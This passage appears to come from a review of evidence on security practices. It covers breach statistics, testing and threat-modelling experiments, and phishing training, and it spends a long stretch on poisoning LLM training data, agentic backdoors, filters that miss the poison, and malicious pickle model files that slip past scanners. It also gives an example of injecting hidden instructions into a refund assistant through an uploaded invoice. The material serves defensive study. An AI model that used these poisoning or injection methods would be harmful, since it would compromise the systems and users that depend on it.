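| At-Bay, an insurer | Claims frequency was 0.19% with Microsoft Exchange and 0.07% with Google's cloud email | Insured firms |
| BitSight, a security-rating company | Firms using one brand of remote-access software were 2.6 times as likely to suffer ransomware | Firms that BitSight could assess from outside |
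| IBM | Secure software engineering went with the largest reduction in the cost of a breach | Firms that had suffered a breach |

Insurers' data cover only firms that chose to buy insurance and that an insurer accepted. If an insurer accepts firms with exposed servers only when they monitor those servers closely, exposed servers will look safer in its data than they are, because it turned away the firms that monitored theirs poorly.

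Marsh looked at each measure without adjusting for the others. A firm that hardens its systems probably also installs updates and watches its logs, so hardening's figure of 5.58 may include the benefits of all three. The figure was 2.92 for the next most effective measure, tight control of administrators' accounts, 1.76 for security training, and 1.56 for email filtering.

Multi-factor authentication came last of the 11 measures Marsh tested, at 1.44. Yet a Microsoft study of individual accounts found that it cut the risk of compromise by 99%. Woods and Seymour suggest that firms apply it inconsistently. If a company protects 990 of its 1,000 accounts, an attacker can look for the other ten. Marsh's clients may also face more capable attackers. And Microsoft was evaluating its own product and would have been less likely to publicise a poor result.

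The distinction between having a measure and using it well also matters for the refund assistant. A company that says "We limit tool permissions" might restrict every function, or every function except refunds.

Differences in company size can obscure the effects of other factors. In a study of web-hosting providers, the number of internet addresses and domains a provider managed explained 71% of the variation in abuse of its network. Dozens of security indicators explained another 3 percentage points, about a tenth of the variation that size left unexplained. Security was still relevant, but ranking providers by abuse would mostly have ranked them by size.

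### Practices that outsiders cannot see

Many of the studies in *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy* relied on external scans, which can detect an old version of a mail server but not whether anyone reviewed the design of the payment system. Patching and attack surface may therefore rank highly partly because researchers can measure them. Design review is missing from the ranking, but that is not evidence that it is ineffective.

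IBM's finding is the most relevant to how developers work. Of 26 factors, building security into software development and operation was associated with the largest reduction in the cost of a breach. But IBM studied the cost of breaches, not their frequency. If secure development prevented all the minor breaches and none of the major ones, the average cost of a breach would rise, and the practice would look harmful even though it had prevented breaches.

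One reason to take the commercial studies seriously is that insurers lose money when their customers are hacked, so they have a strong incentive to learn what works. Woods and Seymour also point out that the measures at the top of their ranking are hard to sell, since a competent IT team can install updates and close ports without buying a new product. However, none of the industry studies went through academic peer review, and several left out details of their methods.

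In 2021, Woods and Böhme reviewed academic studies and concluded that an answer to which measures reduce harm was "unavailable based on current evidence", as quoted in a review by Woods and Seymour. That review, published three years later, did rank measures, partly because it included industry data. It also drew on newer studies and looked for results that several studies shared. Without insurers' white papers, the evidence supports something close to the 2021 conclusion.

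Woods and Böhme treat a firm's level of security as something researchers cannot observe directly and must infer from several imperfect indicators. On this view, an open port may predict break-ins partly because it is a sign of a disorganised IT department. Closing the port would remove one way in without making the department better organised.

### Surveys and certificates

Researchers have also been misled by overlooking whether security investments came before or after a breach. Gandal and colleagues describe two studies of American hospitals. One found that hospitals that invested more in security were more likely to have had a breach. The other separated investments made before a breach from those made afterwards, and found that hospitals that had invested beforehand were less likely to have a later one.

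Gandal and colleagues analysed a compulsory Israeli survey, so firms could not easily opt out, but the analysis covers only the respondents that knew about the government's security guide, about half of the total. The directorate that issued the guide also commissioned the survey.

Their most striking estimate concerns six basic precautions: strong passwords, regular updates, two-factor authentication, malware detection, supported software and encryption. For large firms with high revenues that use cloud services and sell online, adopting all six reduces the estimated chance of having to handle an attack from 80% to 42%. This estimate is very uncertain, as the standard error implies a 95% range from a fall of 81 percentage points to a rise of 5.

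The raw figures are harder to interpret. Among firms with all six precautions, 47% of those that had fully implemented the guide reported an incident, compared with 65% of those that had not. Gandal and colleagues take this difference as a sign that some firms in the 65% group adopted the precautions after an attack. The difference could also reflect general vigilance that a list of precautions does not capture. Among firms without all six, the rates were 38% and 41%, both lower than the rates for firms with all six.

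Certificates seem a convenient measure because they involve some outside checking. Cyber Essentials is a British government scheme that sets out basic security steps, and firms need its certificate to win certain government contracts. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy* describes a study that tested the scheme's measures on four hypothetical firms. The researchers drew 200 vulnerabilities at random from a list of 10,000 and found that 137 could have affected the firms. The measures fully or partly dealt with 98.5% of those 137.

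This does not mean that certified firms suffer 98.5% fewer attacks. The study assumed that firms installed updates promptly, which real firms often fail to do, and attackers do not pick vulnerabilities at random. Comparing claims from certified and uncertified firms would be more realistic, but the two groups may differ in other ways. Firms that get certified because they want government contracts, for example, may be larger, better run or more attractive targets.

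Certification has not always been associated with better technical security. Gandal and colleagues cite a study of Norwegian electricity-grid operators that found mixed effects from ISO/IEC 27001, the international standard for managing information security.

### What the makers of secure-development methods offer as proof

Kudriavtseva and Gadyatskaya (2022), in *Secure Software Development Methodologies*, reviewed 28 complete methods for secure development published between 2004 and 2022, of which 14 came from industry, six from governments and eight from academic researchers. They concluded that none of the 20 industry and government methods came with evidence that it was effective.

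Several publishers cited years of experience to support their advice. SAP compared its method with NIST's framework and found that its method covered nearly everything NIST recommended. Like the agreement between ETSI and NIST, this overlap doesn't test whether the advice works.

Microsoft has the best claim to be an exception. It introduced its Security Development Lifecycle in 2004 and says the method has reduced the number of vulnerabilities found in its main products after release. In 2023, Steve Lipner and Michael Howard, who had published early accounts of this work, reported a significant reduction. This is encouraging, particularly for products that so many people attack. But Microsoft was judging its own work, and its programmers' tools and the behaviour of outside researchers also changed over those years. The claim, as Kudriavtseva and Gadyatskaya describe it, involves no comparison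 with similar products made without the method.

The academic methods did only slightly better. Five of the eight had no test of effectiveness, and two had partial demonstrations that covered requirements and design. The remaining method had a before-and-after case, an accounting system that suffered 129 security breaches in three years of use. In the year after its developers applied the method, they found none.

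A drop from 43 breaches a year to zero is far too large to be chance if the breaches were independent, but they may not have been. If one attacker exploited the same vulnerability 129 times, fixing it would have had the same result even without a new method. Kudriavtseva and Gadyatskaya add that it is unclear whether the company had used any secure-development method before. If it had not, the case might show only that doing something about security is better than doing nothing.

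Kudriavtseva and Gadyatskaya excluded methods written for a particular technology, so their review does not assess guidance specific to machine learning. It does include the general NIST framework from which Booth and colleagues took most of the tasks in their guidance for AI. NIST says the framework's practices can help reduce the number of software vulnerabilities, but Kudriavtseva and Gadyatskaya found no experimental results or other evidence for the claim.

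## Controlled experiments on reviews, threat modelling and training

Experimenters can avoid much of the confounding in observational studies. They give people a system, tell them how to search it and count what they find, ideally after assigning the search techniques at random. But they usually count flaws or clicks on bad links, and very few could run an experiment long enough to count thefts. The experiments below also used conventional software or company email, so applying their results to machine learning requires extrapolation.

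### Four searches of one medical-records system

In *Do I really need all this work to find vulnerabilities?*, Elder, Zahan and colleagues (2022) used four methods to search for vulnerabilities in OpenMRS, an open-source medical-records system with nearly four million lines of code. They call the work a case study because it covers only one system.

For scripted testing, students and researchers wrote 131 test cases, based mainly on a published security standard, and followed them step by step. For exploratory testing, 62 students on a graduate security course each spent three hours attacking the system however they liked. The other two techniques used two tools each. The dynamic tools send malformed inputs to the running system, and the static tools scan its source code for suspicious patterns.

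| Technique | Vulnerabilities found | More severe ones | Found by no other technique | Students' finds per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted testing | 37 | 32 | 11 | 0.69 |
| Exploratory testing | 185 | 165 | 157 | 2.22 |
| Dynamic tools | 23 | 17 | 13 | 0.55 |
| Static tools | 823 | 142 | 822 | 1.17 |

The four techniques together found 1,033 vulnerabilities, of which 1,003 were each found by only one technique. All four found only one vulnerability in common, a setting that made error pages reveal details of the system. The static tools found no other vulnerability that another technique also found.

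Static tools alone would have given a company by far the longest list but missed 187 of the 329 more severe vulnerabilities (57%). Exploratory testing alone would have missed half of them. Together, the two would have found about 93%, because they found almost entirely different vulnerabilities. These are shares of the known vulnerabilities, and with so little overlap, all four techniques probably missed many more.

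Even two tools of the same type can find very different vulnerabilities. The results of the two static tools had only 10 vulnerabilities in common. One tool found 58 injection faults, in which a system treats text from a user as code or commands, and the other found none. Exploratory testers found 119 of the 150 more severe injection faults.

### What the searches cost

Exploratory testing found the most vulnerabilities per hour. Some of its lead over the other techniques may come from practice, because the students did it at the end of the course, when they knew OpenMRS and security best.

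The hourly figure also counts a finding more than once if several students or teams reported it, which happened often. The 62 students reported 484 vulnerabilities in about 186 hours. After the researchers removed duplicates and mistakes, 185 remained, or roughly one per hour. A company that doubles its number of testers should expect less than double the number of distinct findings.

Experience mattered a great deal with the static tools. Elder and colleagues estimate that the researchers found 18 to 32 vulnerabilities per hour with them, while the students found 1.17. The typical student had a year of industry experience and little background in security. If about 17% of the researchers' finds were more severe, as in the full set, they found three to five of the more severe vulnerabilities per hour. That is higher than the students' rate of about two with exploratory testing, so the ranking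 of the techniques by efficiency could reverse with different staff.

False alarms varied more between tools than between techniques. Only 20 of the static tools' 962 alerts were false, but the researchers accepted any weakness that could contribute to a breach. One dynamic tool had a false-alarm rate of 5%. The other produced 2,862 alerts, of which 91% were false, and nearly all of those false alarms came from a single type of check. That tool also crashed when given more than about six messages at a time, so the low count for dynamic tools is partly a result of limited equipment.

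The students' opinions were a poor guide to the effort each method took. Eight of the 12 teams whose comments the researchers analysed called effort a disadvantage of manual testing, and none called it an advantage. Yet manual testing took no more time per vulnerability than the tools did, according to the teams' own figures. Anyone relying on a survey of these students could easily have concluded that automation saves work.

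Austin and colleagues had earlier compared the same techniques on three smaller medical-records systems and ranked them by speed in almost the opposite order. On one system, they found 71 vulnerabilities per hour with a dynamic tool and 0.40 with exploratory testing. Elder and colleagues suspect that the earlier team counted every alert as a vulnerability, whereas in OpenMRS there were about 34 genuine dynamic-tool alerts for each distinct vulnerability. Static tools also had far higher false-alarm rates in the earlier study, from 74% to 98%. In both studies, each technique found vulnerabilities that the others missed.

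All these systems hold medical records, and other kinds of programs may have different faults. *Vulnerability Detection is Just the Beginning* (2021), the research plan behind the OpenMRS study, proposed a second study on a program in C or C++, which allow memory errors that Java largely prevents.

### Threat modelling

Testers need a running system, but threat modelling can begin with a drawing. In STRIDE, a method from Microsoft, analysts draw how data moves between the parts of a system and look for six kinds of threat:

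- spoofing (pretending to be someone else)
- tampering
- repudiation (denying an action afterwards)
- information disclosure
- denial of service
- elevation of privilege (gaining more authority than one should have)

Researchers judge the resulting list of threats by two shares. Precision is the share of listed threats that are genuine, and recall is the share of genuine threats that made the list:

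precision = TP / (TP + FP), recall = TP / (TP + FN),

where TP is the number of genuine threats listed, FP the number of false alarms and FN the number of genuine threats overlooked. A team that lists 10 genuine threats out of 40 and nothing else has a precision of 100% and a recall of 25%. Recall matters more for security, but it is harder to measure because someone must first compile a complete list of threats.

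*A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants* (2022) compared teams that examined each part of a system separately with teams that examined each interaction between parts. The teams analysed a home-monitoring system, and the experimenters checked the teams' threats against a prepared list. According to *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models* (2024), the teams that examined interactions did better, but the differences in precision and in threats found per unit of time were not statistically significant. The replication left out recall, so it does not show how many threats either kind of team overlooked.

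*Finding Security Threats That Matter* (2019) describes a more realistic comparison in industry, with only one team per method. The team that used STRIDE documented 27 threats. The other team used eSTRIDE, a variant that steers analysts towards fewer threats, and documented 13. Neither team listed a false threat.

The STRIDE team's longer list was not clearly better. In 15 of its 27 entries, the team did not identify an attack scenario or a vulnerability, which would leave a developer unsure what to fix. The eSTRIDE team listed eight high-priority threats, while the STRIDE team listed four. With only two teams, the difference could easily be due to the people involved, but it is a good reason not to judge a design review by the number of threats it lists.

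*Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models* describes a plan to test whether diagrams and language models help people decide which proposed threats are real. It also reports that practitioners in earlier work agreed that threat analysis makes products more secure. Their agreement is some reason for optimism, but it doesn't show that threat analysis works, just as the OpenMRS students' fairly united view of manual testing didn't settle whether they were right.

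### Checklists and language models in code review

A security checklist reminds a reviewer to think about security and suggests where to look. *Less is More* (2022) describes an online experiment designed to separate these two effects. One group reviewed code with an instruction to look for security issues, a second had the same instruction and a checklist, and a third had a checklist tailored to the task. Without the first group, a researcher might credit the checklist with an improvement that came from the instruction alone.

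Language models can now write a whole code review. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024) reports a controlled experiment in which reviewers examined code with planted faults. Some worked unaided, some started from a review by ChatGPT, and others started from a review that already described the planted faults. Those who started from ChatGPT's review found no more of the planted faults than those who worked unaided. On average, ChatGPT had missed more than half of the planted faults, including some of high severity.

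*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) summarises what seems to be the same experiment. The automated reviews redirected the human reviewers' attention and led them to report more low-severity issues. The reviewers did not find more high-severity issues, finish sooner or feel more confident.

Models and people also find different problems in code. *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026) used ChatGPT to review 179 code changes on which people had already made 447 classifiable comments. ChatGPT made the same point as a human reviewer in only 10% of cases. It also raised many issues that the people had not, about 40% of which were meaningful. It could therefore be useful as a second reviewer if someone has time to discard the other 60%. The comments concerned code quality in general, so the percentages may differ for security.

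Evidence from companies is also mixed. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* cites an industrial study of 4,335 code changes in which developers acted on many automated comments but complained that others were wrong or irrelevant. Changes also took longer to close on average, which might mean that developers were fixing more faults or disputing the tool's comments. *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) reports a field experiment at WirelessCar, a Swedish company, in which developers generally preferred AI-led reviews. Their preference depended on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was, and it does not show that they caught more faults.

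Language models have improved considerably since 2024, so ChatGPT's miss rate in the planted-fault experiment is probably out of date. The finding about reviewers may stay valid for longer, because a person who starts with someone else's list is likely to focus on the items in it, whoever wrote it.

### Phishing training

Phishing emails trick people into giving away passwords or opening harmful files. Many companies send their staff simulated phishing emails and show training material to anyone who falls for them. This practice, called embedded training, is easier to study than most security practices because a large company can send thousands of test emails and count the clicks.

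Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2021), in *Phishing in Organizations*, followed more than 14,000 employees of one company for 15 months. Embedded training did not make the employees more resistant to phishing, and its side effects could make them more susceptible. Having employees report suspicious emails was much more useful, because it let the company detect new phishing campaigns quickly with a manageable amount of extra work.

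*Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024) reports a later study, at a partner company, of which part of embedded training has an effect. The benefit came from the periodic reminder to be vigilant, not from the content of the lessons, which even the most susceptible participants considered unhelpful. If this holds elsewhere, a company could replace the lessons with short reminders and lose very little of the benefit.

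These results are a reason to be cautious about Marsh's unadjusted finding that firms with security training made fewer insurance claims. The phishing studies measured clicks on fake emails rather than real losses, and they don't rule out a benefit from other kinds of training, such as teaching developers to analyse a design. But they do show that a very common practice can have little of its intended effect.

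### From a found flaw to a prevented theft

Finding a flaw prevents nothing until someone fixes it, and customers who run the software themselves must also install the fix. OpenMRS requires at least two reviewers for every code change and has a security group that receives reports, including findings from student groups. In a notice copied in GitLab's advisory database, OpenMRS announced that an outside company's penetration test had found vulnerabilities and that fixes were available. It strongly recommended that users upgrade the affected modules.

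Attackers can also switch to another flaw. Suppose the refund assistant has ten flaws, any of which would let a thief collect refunds on strangers' orders. A review that finds nine of them has a recall of 90% and would score very well in the experiments above, but if the tenth is easy to find, the company may lose just as much money as before.

A single design change, such as making the payment system check who owns the order, can sometimes close all ten routes. This is a good argument for design review, but the benefit depends on reviewers noticing the missing check, and none of these experiments shows how often they would.

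### A design review for the refund assistant

The managers could first ask two people to review the design separately. Each would draw the path from the customer's upload through the document reader, the model and the refund function to the payment system, then apply the six STRIDE categories to every step. When they consider "elevation of privilege" at the last step, they should ask whose authority the payment system is accepting. They should describe each threat with an attack scenario, such as "a customer uploads an invoice with hidden instructions to refund order 5512", so that developers know what to fix and testers know what to try.

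Reviewers should finish their own lists before consulting a language model, since the planted-fault experiment suggests that an automated list can steer people's attention. They can then check the model's suggestions for anything they missed.

Two separate lists also give a rough estimate of recall. Suppose the first reviewer lists 12 genuine threats and the second lists 10, with six in common. The first reviewer caught six of the second's 10, or 60%. If the first reviewer also caught 60% of all the threats, there are 12 / 0.6 = 20 in total. The two lists contain 16 different threats, so both reviewers missed about four. The true total is probably higher, because threats that one reviewer finds hard to notice are usually hard for the other too.

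After the review, the company should still run a static tool on the connecting code and have a few people spend an afternoon trying to steal refunds from a test copy. The OpenMRS results suggest these searches will find different faults, although testers may need to repeat an attack if the model responds differently to the same message. After a developer adds the ownership check to the payment system, the testers should try the attack on order 5512 again.

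## Experiments on training data and model files

Researchers who test safeguards for data sets and model files can plant poisoned documents or malicious files themselves, then count exactly how many a safeguard misses. This is hard to do for a design review. The results below come from machine-learning artifacts, so we don't have to extrapolate from conventional software, although many of the models were much smaller than those that companies deploy.

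Some of these experiments measure prevention, which means keeping backdoors out of the finished model or stopping malicious code from running. Others measure only detection, which means whether a tool flags the bad data or file. A few show only that a team can produce the documentation.

### How many poisoned documents an attacker needs

In pretraining, a language model first learns from a huge collection of text, much of it from the public web. An attacker who gets pages into that collection can plant a backdoor by repeatedly pairing a trigger phrase with an unwanted behaviour. The model behaves normally without the phrase, so it passes ordinary tests.

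Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the training text to poison a model. This was fairly reassuring, because larger models train on more text and so would take more poisoned text. At 0.1%, an attacker would need 260 million poisoned tokens (words or parts of words) for a model trained on 260 billion.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), a team from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, mixing 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text at random. The documents were meant to plant a backdoor that would make a model produce gibberish after a trigger.

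The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents but failed with 100. The largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of their training tokens. The number of poisoned examples also mattered far more than their share in fine-tuning, even when the team increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

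Gibberish is a fairly mild result. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoors survive post-training, which turns a raw model into a useful assistant, but they found that further training on clean text slowly weakened a similar backdoor.

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a more dangerous behaviour through the whole training process. They poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining text, then used only clean data to turn each model into an agent that issues commands on a computer. With the more effective of two triggers, the largest model (4 billion parameters) issued the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of prompts. With the other trigger, it did so on 10.5%. Models trained without poison never issued the command. The poisoned models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for the clean model, so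 a buyer could not have detected the backdoor from those scores alone.

However, 0.1% of that text was about 500,000 documents. When Hu and colleagues used only 2,500, the success rate with the weaker trigger fell from 20% to 1.4%, in single training runs. The figure of 250 therefore holds for a simple backdoor measured before post-training, and an attacker who wants a more harmful one may need many more documents. On the other hand, the success rate at a given percentage of poisoned text rose steeply with model size, and Hu and colleagues could not afford to train a model near the size of a leading commercial one.

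### Reading a random sample

Suppose a developer has 10 million documents, of which 250 are poisoned, and reviewers read 10,000 chosen at random. The chance that they see even one poisoned document is

1 − (1 − 250/10,000,000)^10,000 ≈ 22%.

Reviewers would need to read about 120,000 documents to have a 95% chance of finding a poisoned one, which would take 2,000 hours at a minute each. This also assumes that they recognise every poisoned document they read. If they recognise only half, reading 10,000 documents gives them a 12% chance of finding any. Finding one would still be valuable because they could search for similar documents, but the other 249 poisoned documents would remain in the collection until someone did.

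Sampling works much better on a small data set when a poisoner needs a roughly fixed number of examples, because those examples make up a larger share of the data. If 250 of the mail-order company's 50,000 support tickets are poisoned, a random sample of 1,000 will include at least one poisoned ticket more than 99% of the time. The company could reasonably spend two days reading tickets, but the maker of the downloaded model could not rely on the same method.

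### Filters that inspect the data

An automatic filter can check every document, and it doesn't have to be perfect to make an attack harder. If 250 poisoned documents must get through, the attacker has to submit 625 when the filter catches 60% of them and 25,000 when it catches 99%. Hu and colleagues argue that filters need near-perfect recall. That may be true against an attacker who can publish without limit, but a filter with much lower recall would stop someone who can plant only a few hundred pages.

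Some filters catch almost nothing, though. *Interactive Backdoor Attacks in LLM-Based Proactive Dialogue Systems* (2026) describes a test of three filters on poisoned conversations written to steer users towards a target. Two filters that apply rules about words rejected none of the conversations. The third, a language model that screens for unsafe replies, rejected between 0.4% and 0.6%. The experiment measured only detection. The result is not very surprising, because recommending the wrong product is not the kind of unsafe reply the model screens for.

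*GradSentry* (2026) reports a much better result with a filter for fine-tuning data. The filter examines the change each training example would make to the model and discards examples whose changes have an unusual pattern. The researchers also tested it against attackers who knew how it worked, where it set its threshold and which part of the model it examined. The filter caught every poisoned example on three question-answering data sets. The researchers also measured whether this prevented the attack, and found that its success rate fell from between 66% and nearly 100% to zero.

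On one of the data sets, the reported scores imply that about 43% of the examples the filter discarded were clean, though the model's accuracy did not fall. A more important limitation is that the filter's designers also designed the attacks on it, and they used only a conventional backdoor with a fixed trigger and a fixed output. An outsider with a month to work on it might find an attack they did not think of.

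Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, created poisoned training data that is much harder to recognise. They instructed a model to favour a target, such as the United Kingdom, collected ordinary-looking answers from it, and removed any references to the target that they could detect. Models trained on these answers began to name the target when asked about their favourite things, while models trained on clean answers almost never did.

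Draganov and colleagues tried 11 defences on the data, and none reliably stopped the attack. One used a language model that was given the target and an exact description of how the attack worked. Another used a model to rewrite every answer. They also trained a classifier on examples of the poison, but it sorted answers into five categories with only about 30% accuracy, compared with 20% for guessing. Some of the same filters stopped conventional poisoning, so bad filter design doesn't fully explain the failure. Because some defences used knowledge of the attack, these results are stronger evidence against filtering than a test in which only the attacker knows the other side's method.

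In most of these experiments, however, every training example was poisoned. When Draganov and colleagues mixed in clean data, the effect depended on the percentage of examples that were poisoned, unlike in Souly and colleagues' experiments. A data set with 2,000 poisoned examples out of 5,000 was as potent as one with 4,000 out of 10,000. A thief who files a few hundred of the company's 50,000 tickets would probably achieve little this way. The danger is greater if the company downloads a whole set of machine-written examples from a stranger.

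### Deduplication and provenance

Deduplication removes repeated documents, so it would hinder an attacker who posts one page 250 times but not one who writes 250 different pages. Hu and colleagues did not test this. They added their poison to a collection that other people had already cleaned, so its filters and any deduplication could not remove the poison. The other poisoning experiments did not measure the effect of deduplication either.

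The evidence on provenance is just as thin. Hu and colleagues recommend preferring trusted sources, and Draganov and colleagues recommend combining provenance with audits of the data and the finished model. Neither team compared a model trained on data of verified origin with one trained on data of unverified origin, so neither tested whether checking provenance prevents failures.

There is still a decent argument for provenance records. If nobody can recognise poisoned data by reading it, knowing who wrote it may be the only useful clue. But a record of origin does not make the contents safe. Souly and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens, and a provenance record for the altered text would still correctly list Wikipedia as the source.

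The company has the same problem with its tickets, which all come from its own help desk and were written by the public. It would learn more by recording which account filed each ticket and whether that account had bought anything. An attacker would then need many accounts with real purchases, which would cost money, though nobody has measured how many attackers that would deter.

### Why opening a model file can run a program

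A trained model is mostly a long list of numbers, but some model file formats can also contain instructions. Python, the language most machine-learning engineers use, has a built-in format called pickle that can save almost any object. A pickle file is a series of instructions for rebuilding the object, and these can include importing a function and calling it. Just loading a malicious pickle file can therefore run an attacker's program.

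Other formats, such as Safetensors and GGUF, restrict the file to data in a fixed layout. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined how far these formats had replaced pickle on Hugging Face, the largest public library of models. In March 2025, about 44.9% of repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month contained a pickle model, and 21% had models only in that format.

*DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) found pickle files in only 9.3% of 10,023 popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026. This suggests that people publishing new models mostly choose safer formats, while many older files remain in use. Because the sample excludes older repositories, it doesn't show that pickle's overall share fell from 45% to 9% in a year.

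Risky file formats are much more common than malicious files. Hugging Face's scanner had labelled 21 of the files in Qin and colleagues' collection "unsafe", and another 685 pickle files had no valid scan result. Qin and colleagues inspected all 706 by hand and found nothing malicious. They did not inspect the thousands of files with milder labels, and malicious models have appeared on Hugging Face. Still, most of the files the scanner checks are evidently harmless.

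### What scanners miss

A scanner reads a pickle file's instructions without running them. It usually compares the functions the file would import with a list of dangerous ones, a list of approved ones, or both. A restricted loader checks the functions against an approved list while opening the file and refuses any that aren't on it.

Kellas and colleagues tested two scanners and two restricted loaders on 84 malicious files, some real and some made for research, and 252 harmless ones. Unlike the usual scanner, one of the two, ModelTracer, loads the file and monitors what happens.

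| Tool | Type | Malicious files missed | Harmless files flagged or blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | Scanner | 9 (10.7%) | 16 (6.3%) |
| ModelTracer | Scanner that loads the file | 40 (47.6%) | 0 |
| PyTorch's weights-only loader | Restricted loader | 0 | 95 (37.7%) |
| PickleBall | Restricted loader | 0 | 51 (20.2%) |

The scanners' results show only how well they detect malicious code, whereas the loaders prevented it from running. PickleBall, which Kellas and colleagues built, blocks fewer harmless models because it uses each software library's source code to work out which functions that library's models need. Kellas and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker might still build an attack from permitted functions, although they knew of no such case.

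People are also likely to switch off a loader that blocks more than a third of harmless files. The developers of the flair library disabled PyTorch's restricted loader so that their models would open. A company might believe it has this protection when a library has turned it off.

Qin and colleagues ran a larger comparison, with 92 malicious files and 959 harmless ones. ModelScan missed 8.4% of the malicious files it managed to scan. The figures imply that it returned no result for another nine malicious files, which that percentage leaves out. A company that treated files with no result as safe would have let in 16 of the 92, or 17%.

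PickleScan, the scanner that Hugging Face uses, flagged every malicious file it scanned, but also 28.7% of the harmless ones. If 10 of every 10,000 downloaded files were malicious, a scanner with these error rates would raise nearly 2,900 alarms per 10,000 files, and only 10 would be real. Staff would probably start dismissing alarms without reading them long before they reached a real one.

Qin and colleagues' own scanner, DITTO, works out what a file would do with each suspicious function and uses a language model to assess whether that looks malicious. It found all 92 malicious files and flagged an average of seven harmless ones. These results are excellent, but the same team built the scanner and the benchmark, which includes attacks the team discovered. The results also depended on the language model. With one smaller model, DITTO missed 24 of the 92 files, though Qin and colleagues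 say the missed files were demonstrations rather than attacks that would do real harm.

An attacker who knows about DITTO could put text in the file to mislead the language model. Qin and colleagues' preliminary attempt at this failed, but they accept that a more sophisticated one might succeed. Kellas and colleagues also made two malicious models that got past two leading scanners, so a scanner that catches old attacks may still miss new ones.

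### Safe formats and signatures

The company can avoid most of this by accepting only files in a data-only format such as Safetensors. The software that loads a Safetensors file has no instruction for calling a function, so the protection does not depend on a scanner recognising an attack. The main evidence for this is the format's specification and the independent security audits that Kellas and colleagues mention, not an experiment that counted attacks.

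The engineers still have to check which file their software opens. Publishers who convert a model to Safetensors often leave the pickle version beside it, and people who fine-tune a safe model sometimes add a pickle file with their training settings.

A safe file format also doesn't change what the model has learned. Hu and colleagues' poisoned models would have the same backdoor if they were saved in Safetensors, because the backdoor is in the weights.

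Signing addresses a different risk, that somebody replaces or alters the file on its way to the company. The publisher calculates a hash, a short code that changes if even one byte of the file changes, and signs it with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the secret key signed exactly this file. The signature will still be valid if the publisher unknowingly trained on poisoned data or is the attacker.

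Nathanson, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *AI Bill of Materials and Beyond*, demonstrated hash checking. They changed a single byte in one piece of a model, and their loading software blocked it because the hash no longer matched. The software also blocked one file in an unsafe format. Both are cases of prevention, but a test of two files shows only that the checks were active. Their scheme has a field for signatures, but they did not test whether signing prevents compromises, which would be hard to do without following many organisations for years.

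### Looking for a backdoor in the finished model

A signed model in a safe format can still contain a backdoor, so the company might want to test the downloaded model for one. Researchers have made some progress on such tests since Ashmore and colleagues' 2019 survey, mostly on small models.

One way to look for backdoors requires only the ability to send the model text. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) describes feeding a model's output back to it as the next input until a hidden behaviour appears. This exposed backdoors in five of six models, while asking the same question repeatedly worked on only one of 120 combinations of prompt and model. The looping method missed one type of model entirely. With only six models, the result is consistent with a true detection rate anywhere from about 36% to over 99%.

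Other researchers examine the weights without running the model, so they don't have to guess the trigger. In *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) studied adapters, which are small files that modify a larger model. Their detector separated poisoned adapters from clean ones with 100% accuracy across three model families. However, it learned from labelled examples of both, and a backdoor made differently might not resemble those examples.

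Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, used no labelled examples and fixed the detection rule before creating the test cases. The rule identified part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors, on two models that are tiny by current standards. It did less well on eight models that Khilar seems to have trained to hide the trigger. Traces of the trigger remained in particular places in the weights, but it no longer ranked first overall, so a defender who didn't already know where to look could miss it.

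All three experiments measured detection. In *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, Tanveer (2026) recommends using a fourth detector, which examines the weights and tests the running model, to decide which models deserve a closer look, but not to certify that a model is clean. The same advice seems right for the other detectors, because a pass is as weak as evidence of security here as it is in penetration testing.

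Auditors can also question a model after training. Draganov and colleagues found that such audits sometimes revealed that something was wrong when every data filter had failed. The audits did worse when the model showed its hidden preference only after being given a password.

If the company uses one of these detectors for NIST's backdoor-scanning task, the company's record should state which detector it used, which kinds of backdoor the detector's makers tested it on, and how many it missed in those tests.

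### Bills of materials

A software bill of materials lists the components of a program, so that a company can check whether it uses any with a known fault. An AI bill of materials extends the list to models and data sets. Nathanson and colleagues, at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, used three pilots to develop an AI bill of materials, and they report what went wrong.

The first pilot produced a form with ten categories of information, including training, testing and deployment. A completed form was not enough to understand the model's security. Many answers relied on statements from the publisher that nobody could check, and filling in the form by hand was too much work to repeat for many models.

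They then tried the form on the laboratory's internal language-model platform and filled one in for Meta's Llama 3.3 models. Many questions required information that the publisher had never released. They concluded that a list of ingredients does not show how those ingredients combine to create a vulnerability, and that documentation without testable evidence gives no assurance. This conclusion is a judgement from experience, since neither pilot compared the number of failures with and without the form.

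For the third pilot, Nathanson and colleagues replaced most of the questions with automated checks, in a scheme called AI Risk Scanning (AIRS). Its 41 fields include the hash of every file, the formats the loading software will accept and the results of searches for backdoors. The two blocked files described above come from this pilot, so it went slightly beyond documentation.

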